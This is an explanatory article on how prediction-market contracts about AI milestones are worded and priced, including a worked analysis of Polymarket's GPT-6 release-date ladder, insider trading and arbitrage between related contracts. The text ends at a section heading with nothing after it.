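# Prediction markets on AI milestones: how conditional and dated questions are built and priced

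## How event contracts work and how an AI milestone becomes a question

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. Most of the trading concerns sport, politics and cryptocurrency prices, but a small part concerns AI milestones, such as when a company will release its next model, which laboratory's model will top a public ranking at the end of the month, or whether OpenAI will announce that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do). Traders lose money when they are wrong, so journalists and researchers often quote the prices as forecasts. Whether an AI contract's price should be treated as a forecast depends on exactly what the contract pays for, by what date, and how many people trade it.

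### What a share costs and what it pays

Prediction markets trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. One contract on Polymarket, a prediction market built on cryptocurrency, is titled "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?" In late April 2026, Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), a listing of Polymarket contracts, listed it at 16%. Fees aside, a Yes share then cost about 16 cents and a No share about 84. If OpenAI makes the announcement in time, each Yes share pays a dollar, a gain of 84 cents, and the No shares are worthless. If 2026 ends without an announcement, each No share pays a dollar, a gain of 16 cents.

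A trader who thinks the chance of an announcement is 25% values a Yes share at 25 cents. Buying at 16 cents gains that trader 9 cents a share on average, and the buying pushes the price up. Another trader, who thinks the chance is 5%, values a No share at 95 cents, buys it for 84, and pushes the Yes price down. The price settles where nobody with money to commit sees enough profit in moving it further. By convention, the Yes price is therefore read as a probability, called the implied probability, so 16 cents means 16%. This reading is only approximate, because richer traders can move the price more, and someone who must wait most of a year to collect 9 cents may prefer to use the money elsewhere.

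Still, the convention holds up well on average. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) collects every trade on Polymarket's first-generation exchange between November 2022 and April 2026 and sorts those in resolved markets into ten price bands. In every band, the average payout was within a cent of the average price. Shares trading around 5 cents paid back about 0.2 cents less than they cost, and shares around 85 cents paid back about 1 cent more. This is a mild form of the racetrack pattern where bettors overpay for longshots.

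This is weaker evidence about AI contracts than the number of trades suggests. Of the roughly 1.01 million ordinary Yes/No markets that Qin and Yang compare by category, about 94% concern sport, crypto or price movements, and 3,969 are labelled "Sci-Tech". The averages also give a trade made minutes before a final whistle the same weight as one made a year before a deadline. Good calibration across these markets therefore does not show whether 16% was a sensible price for an AGI announcement.

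An event contract is easier to resell than a bookmaker's bet, so its price moves with the news. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of prediction-market designs, point out that a bookmaker's customer holds a personal promise at personal odds, whereas all shares in a given outcome are identical and have the same payout, whatever their holders paid. Someone who bought Yes at 16 cents can therefore sell at 30 after a promising rumour, before the question resolves. The payouts are also funded from the start. On Polymarket, one dollar of collateral creates one Yes share and one No share, and the winning share redeems for that dollar.

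Polymarket and Kalshi, its main rival, both match traders through an order book, a list of open offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). In an example from Polymarket's documentation, the best bid for Yes is 34 cents and the best ask is 40. The site displays the midpoint, 37%, although a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller gets 34. If the gap between bid and ask exceeds 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade, however old. A new market has no price until two orders match, such as a bid of 60 cents for Yes and one of 40 cents for No, which together cover the dollar needed to create one Yes share and one No share. These details matter little in a busy market, but many AI markets are quiet, and their displayed percentage can be a midpoint at which nobody has traded. A few professionals also supply most of the standing offers. Qin and Yang found that the top 1% of accounts posting such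 offers made up 84% of the volume from them.

### Where people forecast AI milestones

Four sites matter for AI questions, and only two of them use real money.

Polymarket began as a crypto platform outside US regulation. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) reports that it paid a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and agreed in 2025 to buy a licensed exchange for $112 million so that it could serve Americans legally. It now runs a regulated US venue beside the older international one. When traders dispute an outcome on the crypto platform, an outside system called the UMA oracle settles it. Holders of the UMA cryptocurrency vote on the answer, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to those on the winning side, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains. This rewards voting for whatever the other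 voters will choose, which is usually the truth.

Kalshi chose to be regulated from the start. The CFTC approved it as an exchange in November 2020, and Kalshi's own staff decide whether an event has met a contract's terms.

Manifold runs on mana, a play currency that users cannot cash out. Its attraction is that users can write their own questions. Real-money platforms do not allow this, according to an Asterisk (2026) essay on what prediction markets are good for. Someone who wants a question about AGI in 2035 can post one, but a trader who forecasts wrongly loses only mana.

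Metaculus has collected forecasts on technology for more than ten years, but it is not a market. Forecasters submit probabilities or dates, and the site combines them and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. Nobody buys or sells anything, so the site's numbers are aggregates of stated opinions, not prices. People often quote them next to market prices as if the two were equivalent.

Trading on real-money prediction markets has grown rapidly. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) puts combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket at $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July. *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (Basis Desk, 2026) cites a count from the investment firm a16z crypto of $123.6 billion for all prediction markets in October, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Everything-PR gives October volumes of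 $98.15 billion for Kalshi and $14.77 billion for Polymarket's US venue. These counts come from different trackers but are consistent with each other and with Kalshi's statement, in *Kalshi Becomes $40 Billion Company With New Funding Round* (PYMNTS, 2026), that it handles more than 75% of the industry's trading.

These figures make the industry look somewhat larger than it is. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains that the usual measure, notional volume, counts every contract at the one dollar it might pay, whatever the buyer paid. For example, a buyer who spends $16 on a hundred Yes shares at 16 cents each adds $100 to the volume.

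Very little of the money goes to AI contracts. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, reports that about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in the third quarter involved parlays, which combine several bets into one. Sports contracts and parlays together made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, according to UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*, which summarises reporting by Fortune. No published count isolates AI on both exchanges, but the categories that contain it give a rough upper limit. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds 0.5% of Kalshi's volume in "Science and Technology", against 77% in sports. For Polymarket, the nearest figure is a share of markets rather than money. Qin and Yang list 3,969 markets under "Sci-Tech", about 0.4% of those they compare. Both categories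 also include many contracts unrelated to AI. Some AI-related contracts, such as those on chipmakers' market values, may be listed under finance instead, so the upper limit is not exact.

An Asterisk survey of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts from January 2024 to early March 2026 found dozens of markets tracking AI, with $25 million of volume on which lab would have the top model on a given date. Over the same period, traders put $288 million into contracts on whether the US government would shut down.

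Thin trading probably costs accuracy where AI forecasts need it most. Among markets that ran for 90 days or more, Asterisk found that higher volume went with better accuracy; among shorter ones it found no significant relationship. The essay also recalls Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 numbers, which averaged $8,000 each. One of them, on German case counts passing 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and resolved Yes. (The author used to work for Metaculus and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so has some interest in the failings of markets. The volume figures do not depend on that.)

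### From a milestone to something checkable

Markets can seldom settle the AI questions that people argue about. Astral Codex Ten names three: whether the AI bubble will pop, whether scaling up current methods will be enough to reach AGI, and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. A contract must pay out on a known date, and the people trading it disagree about the answer and have money at stake. Its drafter must therefore replace the milestone with a proxy that a stranger can check. The drafter does this in the resolution rule, the text that defines the event, the deadline and the source that decides the outcome. For example, in March 2026 the aggregator PredictMarketCap listed a Polymarket contract related to the bubble question, on an "AI Industry Downturn" by the end of the year, with $1.8 million of volume.

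Once a contract uses a stand-in for the milestone, its price reflects the chance of the stand-in. The OpenAI contract pays on an announcement, and a company can announce AGI without having it, or have it and keep quiet. The chance of an announcement is therefore the chance of AGI times the chance that OpenAI would announce it, plus the chance of no AGI times the chance that OpenAI would announce it anyway. Suppose traders see a 10% chance of AGI by the deadline, a 70% chance that OpenAI would announce it, and a 10% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI if it didn't have it. The contract should cost 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 16 cents. If they instead put those chances at 30%, 50% and 1 in 70, the price is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 1/70, also 16 cents. The price alone therefore can't show whether traders see a 10% or a 30% chance of AGI.

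A place on a leaderboard is easier to check but measures something narrower. Contracts on the "best AI model" mostly rely on Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer. According to DeFi Rate, a guide to these markets, the December contracts pay on first place in Arena's text ranking at a set time, without the site's correction for style. Leading the coding ranking does not count. Kalshi lists the candidates by model and Polymarket by company, so their prices for the same month may not be comparable. Asterisk harshly criticizes these contracts, arguing that votes are not objective scores and that Kalshi's weekly version covers too short a time to help anyone make a decision. That seems right as a complaint about usefulness, but it does not make the prices wrong as forecasts of who will top Arena.

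Even in mathematics, where a proof is either correct or not, a milestone can be dated in several ways. A contract on a famous problem could pay when a proof appears online, when a journal publishes it, or when a prize committee accepts it, and these events can be years apart.

Richard Borghesi, a finance researcher quoted in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, warns that a price on a scientific question may reflect only passing sentiment or "the way a contract happens to be written". On Polymarket, for example, traders bet more than $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit in a given month. He then appeared in jackets that some news outlets called suits and others did not. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the UMA voters changed sides several times before settling on No. Words used in questions about AI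 milestones, such as "release", "announce" and "achieve", leave at least as much room for argument as "suit".

### Five forms of question

After choosing a stand-in for the milestone, the drafter has to decide how the question will refer to time. Nearly all AI contracts do this in one of five forms, shown here with simplified examples.

| Form | AI example | What pays |
|---|---|---|
| Single deadline | Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027? | Yes, if the announcement comes at any time before the deadline |
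| Deadline ladder | Will OpenAI release GPT-6 by 30 June? By 30 September? By 31 December? | Yes on every deadline that the release meets |
| Mutually exclusive date ranges | In which quarter will OpenAI release GPT-6? | Only the range that contains the release date |
| Snapshot | Which company's model will rank first on Arena at noon on 30 June? | Only the company in first place at that moment |
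| Conditional market | If OpenAI announces AGI before 2030, will US unemployment pass 10% within a year? | Yes or No as usual if the announcement comes; otherwise the site cancels the trades and refunds them |

Single deadlines and ladders consist of by-date questions, which resolve Yes if the event happens at any time before the deadline. A snapshot question depends only on what is true on the specified date. If a company leads the ranking all spring but loses first place on 29 June, a snapshot question on whether it leads on 30 June resolves No, even though a by-date question on whether it would reach first place would have resolved Yes.

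Ladders and date ranges are easy to confuse because both appear as a column of dates with a percentage beside each. Polymarket groups related contracts on one page, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that on some of these pages only one answer can be correct, while on others several can. Date ranges exclude one another, so their prices should add up to about a dollar if the list covers every outcome, including "later" and "never". Drafters sometimes miss outcomes, as Rahman and colleagues describe. Polymarket offered 15 names for the person an HBO documentary would identify as the inventor of Bitcoin, but the film named someone else, and only an "other" option covered that result.

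The rungs of a ladder overlap, since anything that happens by June has also happened by December. In June 2026, Scientific American reported a two-rung ladder on whether a quantum computer would derive the private key to a Bitcoin address: 3% by the end of 2026 and 16% by the end of 2027. The 16% includes the 3%, so the chance that it happens during 2027 is the difference, 13%. The two figures would add up to a 19% chance by the end of 2027 only if they were for separate date ranges.

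## The GPT-6 release contracts: reading several deadlines as one forecast

Polymarket eventually offered contracts on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6, the successor to GPT-5, by each of at least 13 deadlines. OpenAI released the model in September 2026, so readers can compare what the prices implied at several dates with what happened.

### Thirteen deadlines and one rule

The first contract in the series "GPT-6 released by…?" had a deadline of 31 December 2025. PolymarketScan's *GPT-6 released by…?*, a listing from May 2026, shows three more, for 31 March, 30 June and 31 December 2026. The four contracts had a total volume of $288,150, including $107,893 in the first. Polymarket also opened a contract for 30 September, which was trading by April, and by mid-August it had added much more closely spaced deadlines of 31 July and 7, 14, 21 and 31 August. It added a contract for 15 September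 in mid-August, and by the end of that month Polymarket (2026) also had contracts for 31 October and 30 November.

Apart from the date, the contracts shared one resolution rule, which *GPT-6 released by…?* reproduces on Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket prices. OpenAI had to make GPT-6 available to the general public by 11:59 pm US Eastern time on the contract's date. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join would count, but a closed beta or any other private access would not. The model had to be called GPT-6, or people had to recognise it as a successor to GPT-5 in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3. Anything labelled "GPT-5.5 or similar" did not count. OpenAI's statements were the main evidence, with credible press reports as a check.

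The GPT-6 contracts did not count GPT-5.5. OpenAI released a model with that name in April 2026, and the price of GPT-6 by 30 September fell sharply. Anyone using that price to judge how fast OpenAI was moving would have mistaken a major release for a delay. A broader ladder, Polymarket's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by...?*, stood at 83% for 30 June when GPT-6 by the same date was trading near 10%. The two prices were compatible because either GPT-6 or a strong model under another name would have counted as a frontier model.

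The name became a separate problem on 1 August, when OpenAI announced that its "next major model" was called Astra without saying whether it would be sold as GPT-6. On 7 August, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (商傳媒, 2026), OpenAI said it had slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

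OpenAI settled the name on Thursday 3 September, when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). It was less clear at first whether the public had access, because the release came in phases (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI said the model would go to "a limited set of organizations" that day and to paying ChatGPT users over the coming days (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). By the next day it was reaching Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 Pro plans (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*).

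Access on 3 September looks like the private kind that the rule excludes, so a contract with that deadline would probably have ended in a dispute. But the nearest deadlines were 31 August and 15 September. Under the rule, the eight contracts with deadlines up to 31 August resolve No, and the five from 15 September onwards resolve Yes.

### Turning prices into a timetable

In late July 2026, before the Astra announcement, the GPT-6 contracts stood at about 15% for a release by 21 August, 35% by 31 August and 77% by 30 September. Four calculations turn these three numbers into a forecast of when the model would come out.

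A release that meets one deadline in the ladder also meets every later one, so a later contract can't be worth less than an earlier one if their rules are otherwise the same. The July prices of 15, 35 and 77 follow this ordering rule. When prices break it, traders can profit by buying the later contract and selling the earlier one.

Subtracting one price from the next gives the interval probability, the chance that the release falls between the two dates. For the last ten days of August it is 35 − 15, or 20 points. For September it is 77 − 35, or 42 points. The remaining 23 points cover a release after September or no GPT-6 release at all.

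Dividing an earlier deadline's price by a later one's gives the implied probability that the model is out by the earlier date, given that it is out by the later one. For 31 August and 30 September, this is 35 / 77, or about 45%. Someone who was sure of a release by the end of September, but otherwise agreed with the market, should have put about 45% on a release by the end of August. The division works because every release by 31 August is also a release by 30 September.

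The hazard rate is the chance of a release in the next period, given that none has happened yet. In July the chance of no GPT-6 by the end of August was 100 − 35, or 65%, and the chance of none by the end of September was 23%. The difference, 42 points, was the chance of a release during September. The chance of a September release given none by the end of August was therefore 42 / 65, or about 65%.

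To express that as a daily rate, suppose that the chance of release is the same on each of September's 30 days, and call it h. The chance of getting through all 30 days without a release is then (1 − h) multiplied by itself 30 times, and it must equal 23 / 65, or 0.354:

(1 − h)³⁰ = 0.354, so h = 1 − 0.354^(1/30) ≈ 0.034

The hazard in September is therefore about 3.4% a day. The same method gives the other periods, taking 27 July as the starting date.

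| Period | Interval probability | Points per day | Daily hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July to 21 August | 15 points | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 22 to 31 August | 20 points | 2.0 | 2.6% |
| September | 42 points | 1.4 | 3.4% |
| Later or never | 23 points | | |

The last two columns peak in different periods. A given day in late August was more likely to be the release date than a given day in September, at 2 points against 1.4, partly because a September release requires that OpenAI not release in August. Given no release before September, each day that month was more likely to bring one than a day in late August had been. The points are useful to someone in July choosing a single date to bet on, while the hazard is useful to someone on 1 September estimating the chance of a release the next day.

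The median forecast is the day when the total passes 50%. The total is 35% at the end of August and grows by 3.4% a day, so it takes another seven or eight days to reach 50%, which put the median in late July at about 8 September. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and widened access on the 4th. The forecast was very close, but we can't tell from one release whether ladders are generally good at timing.

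The daily figure looks more precise than it is. The ladder doesn't show how the 42 points are spread within September, so the even spread is an assumption. Companies seldom launch products on a Sunday, and if only September's 22 weekdays are possible, the hazard is about 4.6% on each of them and zero at weekends. Small errors in the prices also change the hazard. If the August and September contracts had been at 38% and 74%, each 3 points from the July figures, it would have been 2.9% a day. At 32% and 80%, it would have been 4.0%. Gaps of several cents between bids and asks are common in these markets, so the prices can't support much more precision than "3 or 4% a day".

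Interval probabilities also help with interpreting news, such as the release of GPT-5.5 in April. On 25 April the 30 September contract stood at 57%, down 20.5 points in a week, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?*. The year-end contract stood at 84%, down only 1.5 points, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*. The implied probability of a release in the last quarter of the year had therefore risen from about 8% (85.5 minus 77.5) to 27% (84 minus 57). Traders expected GPT-6 later than they had a week before, but were almost as confident that it would come out in 2026.

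In the 24 hours before those prices, traders put only $141 through the September contract and $35 through the December one. The September price fell 14.5 points in that time. A fall makes sense, since a company that has just released one major model is less likely to release the next within weeks, but a single person with a few hundred dollars could have changed how far the price fell.

### How a price should fall when nothing happens

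A by-date contract loses value on every day without a release, even if nobody has learned anything else, because less time is left. The July prices imply how fast this should happen. Write F(T) for the July price of a contract with deadline T. If day s arrives with no release and no other news, the contract should be worth

(F(T) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The numerator is the probability, as of July, of a release between day s and the deadline. The denominator is the probability, also as of July, of no release by day s, which we now know is what happened.

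For the 31 August contract on 21 August, this gives (0.35 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 24%. At the late-August hazard of 2.6% a day, the price should be about 13% with five days left and under 3% with one day left. The 30 September contract should fall much more slowly at first, from 77% to 73% on 21 August and 65% on 31 August. If there is still no release by 15 September, it should be at about 41%.

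Selling Yes shares and waiting makes money on average only if a release is less likely than the price implies. The gain on each day without a release compensates the seller for the risk of one. On the evening of 31 August, for example, the September contract would be worth about 65 cents. The next day there would be a 3.4% chance of a release, which would raise the share to a dollar and cost the seller 35 cents, and a 96.6% chance of no release, which would lower the price by a little over one cent. On average, the seller's gains and losses would cancel out.

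This gives a baseline for judging price changes in August. Orrery's listing of the GPT-6 series from about 14 August can be compared with what the July prices implied for that date. The last column comes from a separate ladder, Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), which opened on 1 August and paid if Astra was released under almost any name.

| Deadline | GPT-6, late July | GPT-6 on 14 August if nothing had happened | GPT-6, actual price | Astra, actual price |
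|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August | 15% | 4% | 2% | (no contract) |
| 31 August | 35% | 27% | 11% | 13% |
| 30 September | 77% | 74% | 43% | 78% |

Both later GPT-6 contracts fell far more than the passing of time can explain, but apparently for different reasons. For 31 August, the Astra price was almost as low as the GPT-6 price, so traders did not expect OpenAI to release the model that month. This fits OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that it was slowing down for security tests.

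Traders were as confident as before that Astra would be out by 30 September, giving it a 78% chance, but they doubted whether it would count as GPT-6. Without the second ladder, a reader would probably also have blamed the security delay for the drop from 77% to 43%.

### When two prices seem to disagree

The 43% and 78% figures were compatible because in mid-August nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that Astra would be named GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had called the model Astra 1, for example, the Astra ladder would have paid out at once, while holders of GPT-6 contracts would have had to argue that people recognised the model as GPT-5's successor.

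The two prices also imply a probability that Astra would count as GPT-6 if it came out by 30 September, assuming that any GPT-6 released by then would have been Astra, which seems likely. Dividing the GPT-6 price of 43 by the Astra price of 78 gives 55%. But the two prices may be up to a day or so apart, and the GPT-6 contract had fallen 13.5 points in the 24 hours before Orrery recorded it. Using the previous day's GPT-6 price instead gives 72%.

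The GPT-6 contract for 31 December is harder to explain. It stood at 84%, well above the roughly even chance that Astra would be named GPT-6. Traders may have expected OpenAI to release a second model as GPT-6 before the end of the year, or people to come to accept Astra as the successor after a few months. The price may also have been out of date, since only $287 was traded on that contract in 24 hours.

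New contracts can be even thinner. On 15 August, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* showed a price of 21%, with a gap of 20 cents between the best bid and the best ask. Its total trading volume since opening was $10.64. The price satisfies the ordering rule because it lies between the 11% for 31 August and the 43% for 30 September, but any other price in that range would also satisfy it.

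Some apparent contradictions come from labels. In April, Orrery gave the 30 September contract an expiry date of 30 June, the same as the real 30 June contract. A reader or trading program that relied on the expiry field would have taken its 57% for the chance of a release by 30 June. In the August listing, "by December 31?" was at 0% and "by December 31, 2026?" at 84%. The first was the original 2025 contract, whose title has no year. PolymarketScan lists the 31 March contract at 11.8% but also marks it as resolved, so that figure must date from before the deadline. In each case, the title and rule text together make clear which date applies.

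By about 18 August, according to 商傳媒, the Polymarket price for Astra had risen to 59% for 15 September and fallen to 72% for 30 September. The interval probability for the second half of September had dropped from 38 points to 13 in four days, as traders came to expect an earlier release. The article also says that the chance of GPT-6 by 30 September had slipped slightly from as high as 78% in July, but this compares the July price of the GPT-6 contract with the August price of the Astra contract. The GPT-6 contract had been at 43% only a few days before.

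The article also gives prices from a market on which week the release would fall in. The week from 31 August to 6 September, which includes both 3 and 4 September, was the favourite at about 39%. This is compatible with 59% by 15 September, because that deadline covers the whole week and leaves up to 20 points for the other days before it. The weekly market also separated the first week of September from the second, which Polymarket's Astra ladder could not do because it had no deadline between 31 August and 15 September. The two markets do not line up exactly, since 31 August belongs both to that week and to the August contract.

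Myriad, a smaller prediction market, had 30 September as the most likely deadline for GPT-6, at 31%. If that were the chance of a release by 30 September, it would conflict sharply with the weekly market, which had 39% on just one of the weeks before then. The 31% makes more sense if Myriad's dates excluded one another, so that it was the chance of a release between the previous date on the list and 30 September. It should then be compared with the difference between Polymarket's prices for those two dates. Comparing it with Polymarket's 72% would suggest that Myriad's traders were far more pessimistic than Polymarket's, when they may have largely agreed.

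After the release, Polymarket tightened its wording. *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), which opened on 4 September, requires both "Astra" in the model's name and a version number of 6.1 or higher. It excludes GPT-6 Astra in any form, including its Pro and Fast modes, as well as successors to models like GPT-5.6 Sol. The stricter wording leaves much less room for dispute over names, but it makes the price even less informative about OpenAI's progress, since a much better model under a new name would not count. Shortly after opening, the prices were 29% for 31 October and 74% for 31 December, on a total volume of one dollar.

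### Trading on a release date you already know

Hundreds of people at an AI company may know a release date days in advance, and they can easily profit from it on prediction markets. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The Information also described wider suspicions that some accounts on Polymarket and Kalshi have private information about OpenAI and Google, perhaps because their owners work at those companies.

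The winnings do not prove that the traders had inside information. Polymarket displays each account's trades but not who owns it. With many people betting on release dates, some will look well informed by luck, and others may have followed public rumours. Accounts that repeatedly placed large bets shortly before announcements, and rarely lost, would be much stronger evidence than one good week.

Many companies already banned employees from trading stocks on confidential information, and The Information reported that more of them were responding by making sure these bans also covered prediction markets. Kalshi has joined with the stock exchange operator Nasdaq to strengthen its market surveillance, 商傳媒 reported in August 2026. Regulators already had a rule that applies to at least some of these trades. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, in force since 2011, prohibits trading on confidential information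 in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer. Enforcing it requires finding out who is behind an account.

A real argument for letting insiders trade is that they improve the forecast for everyone who reads the price, including people who never trade. Suppose a contract on a release by Saturday stands at 30%, and an employee who knows that the launch is on Thursday buys until the price reaches 80%. A ladder would show this especially clearly, because the price for the nearest deadline would jump while the prices for later ones hardly moved.

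The employee's profit comes from the people who sold those Yes shares at 30, 50 and 70 cents. They may have judged all the public evidence correctly and still lost. If this happens often enough, it raises costs even for traders who never trade with an insider, because those who post standing offers have to offer worse prices to protect themselves.

For example, suppose that on public evidence a release has a 40% chance, and that one order in ten comes from an insider who knows the answer. The other nine are equally likely to buy or sell. If the release is coming, 55% of orders will be to buy Yes: half of the ordinary 90%, plus all of the insiders' 10%. If it is not coming, only 45% will be. The chance of a release, given that someone has just placed a buy order, is therefore

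(0.40 × 0.55) / (0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.45) ≈ 0.45

The same calculation for a sell order gives 0.35. To break even, someone posting offers must ask 45 cents for a Yes share and bid only 35, even though the fair price on public evidence is 40. An ordinary trader who buys and later sells loses the 10-cent difference. Some will decide not to trade, so the price won't reflect what they know. Insider trading can therefore make a price more accurate in the last few days before a launch but less accurate in the months before, when employees may not know the date either and the forecast depends on other traders.

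An employee may also be able to influence the event. Someone with a large bet on No has a reason to delay a launch by a day, and for contracts like the GPT-6 series, the choice of product name could determine who gets paid.

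## Arbitrage between related contracts on Polymarket

In July, GPT-6 prices rose with each later deadline, as the ordering rule requires. Polymarket's software does not enforce that rule. Each deadline has its own order book, and its price moves only when somebody trades or posts an offer there. The prices stay roughly in order because traders can profit from any that are out of order through arbitrage, a set of trades that cannot lose money. How far out of order two prices can get depends on what those trades earn after costs.

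### Buying early No and late Yes

Suppose a Yes share on a model's release by 30 June costs 30 cents, while a Yes share on its release by 31 December costs only 26. A trader can buy No on June for 70 cents and Yes on December for 26, paying 96 cents for the pair.

| What happens | No on 30 June | Yes on 31 December | The pair pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by 30 June | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Release from 1 July to 31 December | $1 | $1 | $2 |
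| No release by 31 December | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The trader makes at least 4 cents, and $1.04 if the release falls between the deadlines. Someone who gives that a 10% chance expects to make 14 cents. The trader also gets the money back fairly soon. If the release comes by June, the December share can pay out straight away. If it doesn't, the June share pays a dollar, which covers the cost of both shares, and the trader keeps the December share.

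The trade is attractive even when the June and December prices are equal. If both Yes shares cost 30 cents, a December Yes share and a June No share together cost a dollar. Before fees, the pair cannot lose money, and it pays two dollars if the release comes in the second half of the year. Traders should therefore push the December price above the June price, by an amount that depends on how likely they think a release between the two deadlines is.

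All this assumes that the trader can buy at 70 and 26 cents. If 30 and 26 are only the midpoints of 4-cent gaps between bid and ask, the best bid for June Yes is 28 cents, so June No costs 72 cents and December Yes costs 28. The pair then costs exactly a dollar, and the certain profit is gone. The trade works only when the best bid for Yes on the earlier deadline is higher than the best ask for Yes on the later one.

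In a quiet market, this allows large contradictions between the prices of related contracts. In mid-August, the GPT-6 contract for 15 September showed 21% with a 20-cent gap between the best bid and ask, so its ask was about 31 cents. The best bid for the 31 August contract could have risen to 31 cents, almost three times that contract's price at the time, without giving anyone a certain profit.

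Fees take another slice. Polymarket charges takers, the traders who accept a standing offer, and charges nothing to makers, who post the offers. The fee on C shares at price p is

fee = C × rate × p × (1 − p)

Polymarket's fee schedule, introduced on 20 November 2026, sets a rate of 0.05 for technology contracts. The fee is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.30, or 1.05 cents, on the June No share and 0.05 × 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.96 cents, on the December Yes share. These fees reduce the certain profit from 4 cents to about 2, on an outlay of 98. At around these prices, the earlier contract must cost about 2 cents more than the later one before the trade can make a certain profit. That threshold is 2.5 cents when both prices are near 50 cents and half a cent when both are near 5 cents.

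A trader can avoid the fees by posting offers and waiting, but other traders may accept only one of them. A trader who takes standing offers still has to send separate orders to two order books. If the December ask jumps from 26 to 33 cents after the June order has gone through, the pair costs $1.03. The trader can then complete the pair at a likely loss of 3 cents or keep the June share alone, which is a bet against an early release.

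### The same trade in basketball

Basketball has contracts with the same payoffs. A team that wins by two or more points has also won, so a contract on the bigger win can't be worth more than a contract on any win. If the contract on the bigger win is priced higher, a trader can buy Yes on any win and No on the bigger win. The pair pays two dollars if the team wins by exactly one point and one dollar otherwise.

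Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for such cases in the order books of 173 games in February and March 2026. They found 290 episodes in which the pair cost less than a dollar, but the two-dollar payout never happened. The median episode lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of about 1%. Spending up to $100 on each would have earned $559.59 in total. In 77% of the episodes, the offers were too small for a trader to spend the full $100, and the trader could buy about 15 pairs on average.

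Those figures also leave out fees, because Polymarket charged none on these games. It now charges the same 0.05 rate on sports as on technology. At that rate, a 1% profit is enough to cover the fees only if one of the two shares costs about 89 cents or more.

Prices on AI ladders should have fewer chances to become inconsistent with each other. Most of the basketball episodes came in the closing minutes of games, when every basket moves the odds, while a contract on a model release may go weeks without important news. But the two-dollar payout is much more likely on AI ladders. In July, traders put a 42% chance on GPT-6 arriving between the August and September deadlines, far above the usual chance of a one-point win.

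Traders may not bother to correct a small contradiction in an AI ladder. If only 15 pairs are on offer at a profit of 2 cents each, the whole trade earns 30 cents. A later deadline priced a cent or two below an earlier one is probably the result of thin trading.

### Prices that should add up to a dollar

When exactly one outcome can win, as with date ranges, the Yes prices should add up to a dollar. The table shows two ways they might not, with prices in cents.

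| When the model is released | Yes, total too low | Yes, total too high | No, total too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 June | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| 1 July to 31 December | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Later or never | 25 | 27 | 73 |
| Cost of one share of each | 95 | 107 | 193 |
| What those shares pay | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur. If their Yes prices total less than a dollar, a trader can buy one Yes share of each. If the set costs 95 cents, the profit is 5 cents, because one share will pay a dollar. If the Yes prices total more than a dollar, the trader can buy one No share of each. If that set costs $1.93, the profit is 7 cents, because two of the three shares will pay a dollar each. With n outcomes, a full set of No shares pays n − 1 dollars.

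Fees at the 0.05 rate take 3.2 cents of the profit on the Yes shares and 3.4 cents of the profit on the No shares. Total fees stay limited however long the list of outcomes gets, and on a full set of Yes shares that costs less than a dollar, they are always less than 5 cents. A long list is harder to trade, though, because the trader needs a good price on every outcome at nearly the same time.

Buying Yes shares in every outcome guarantees a payout only if the outcomes cover every possibility, and on Polymarket that coverage can change during trading. The company keeps unnamed placeholders in some markets for outcomes that emerge later, such as a new candidate in an election. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* explains that "Other" covers less each time the company names a placeholder, and warns users not to trade "Other" directly. Someone who bought every named outcome plus "Other" could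 receive nothing if an outcome named after the purchase wins.

### Converting No shares with the NegRisk adapter

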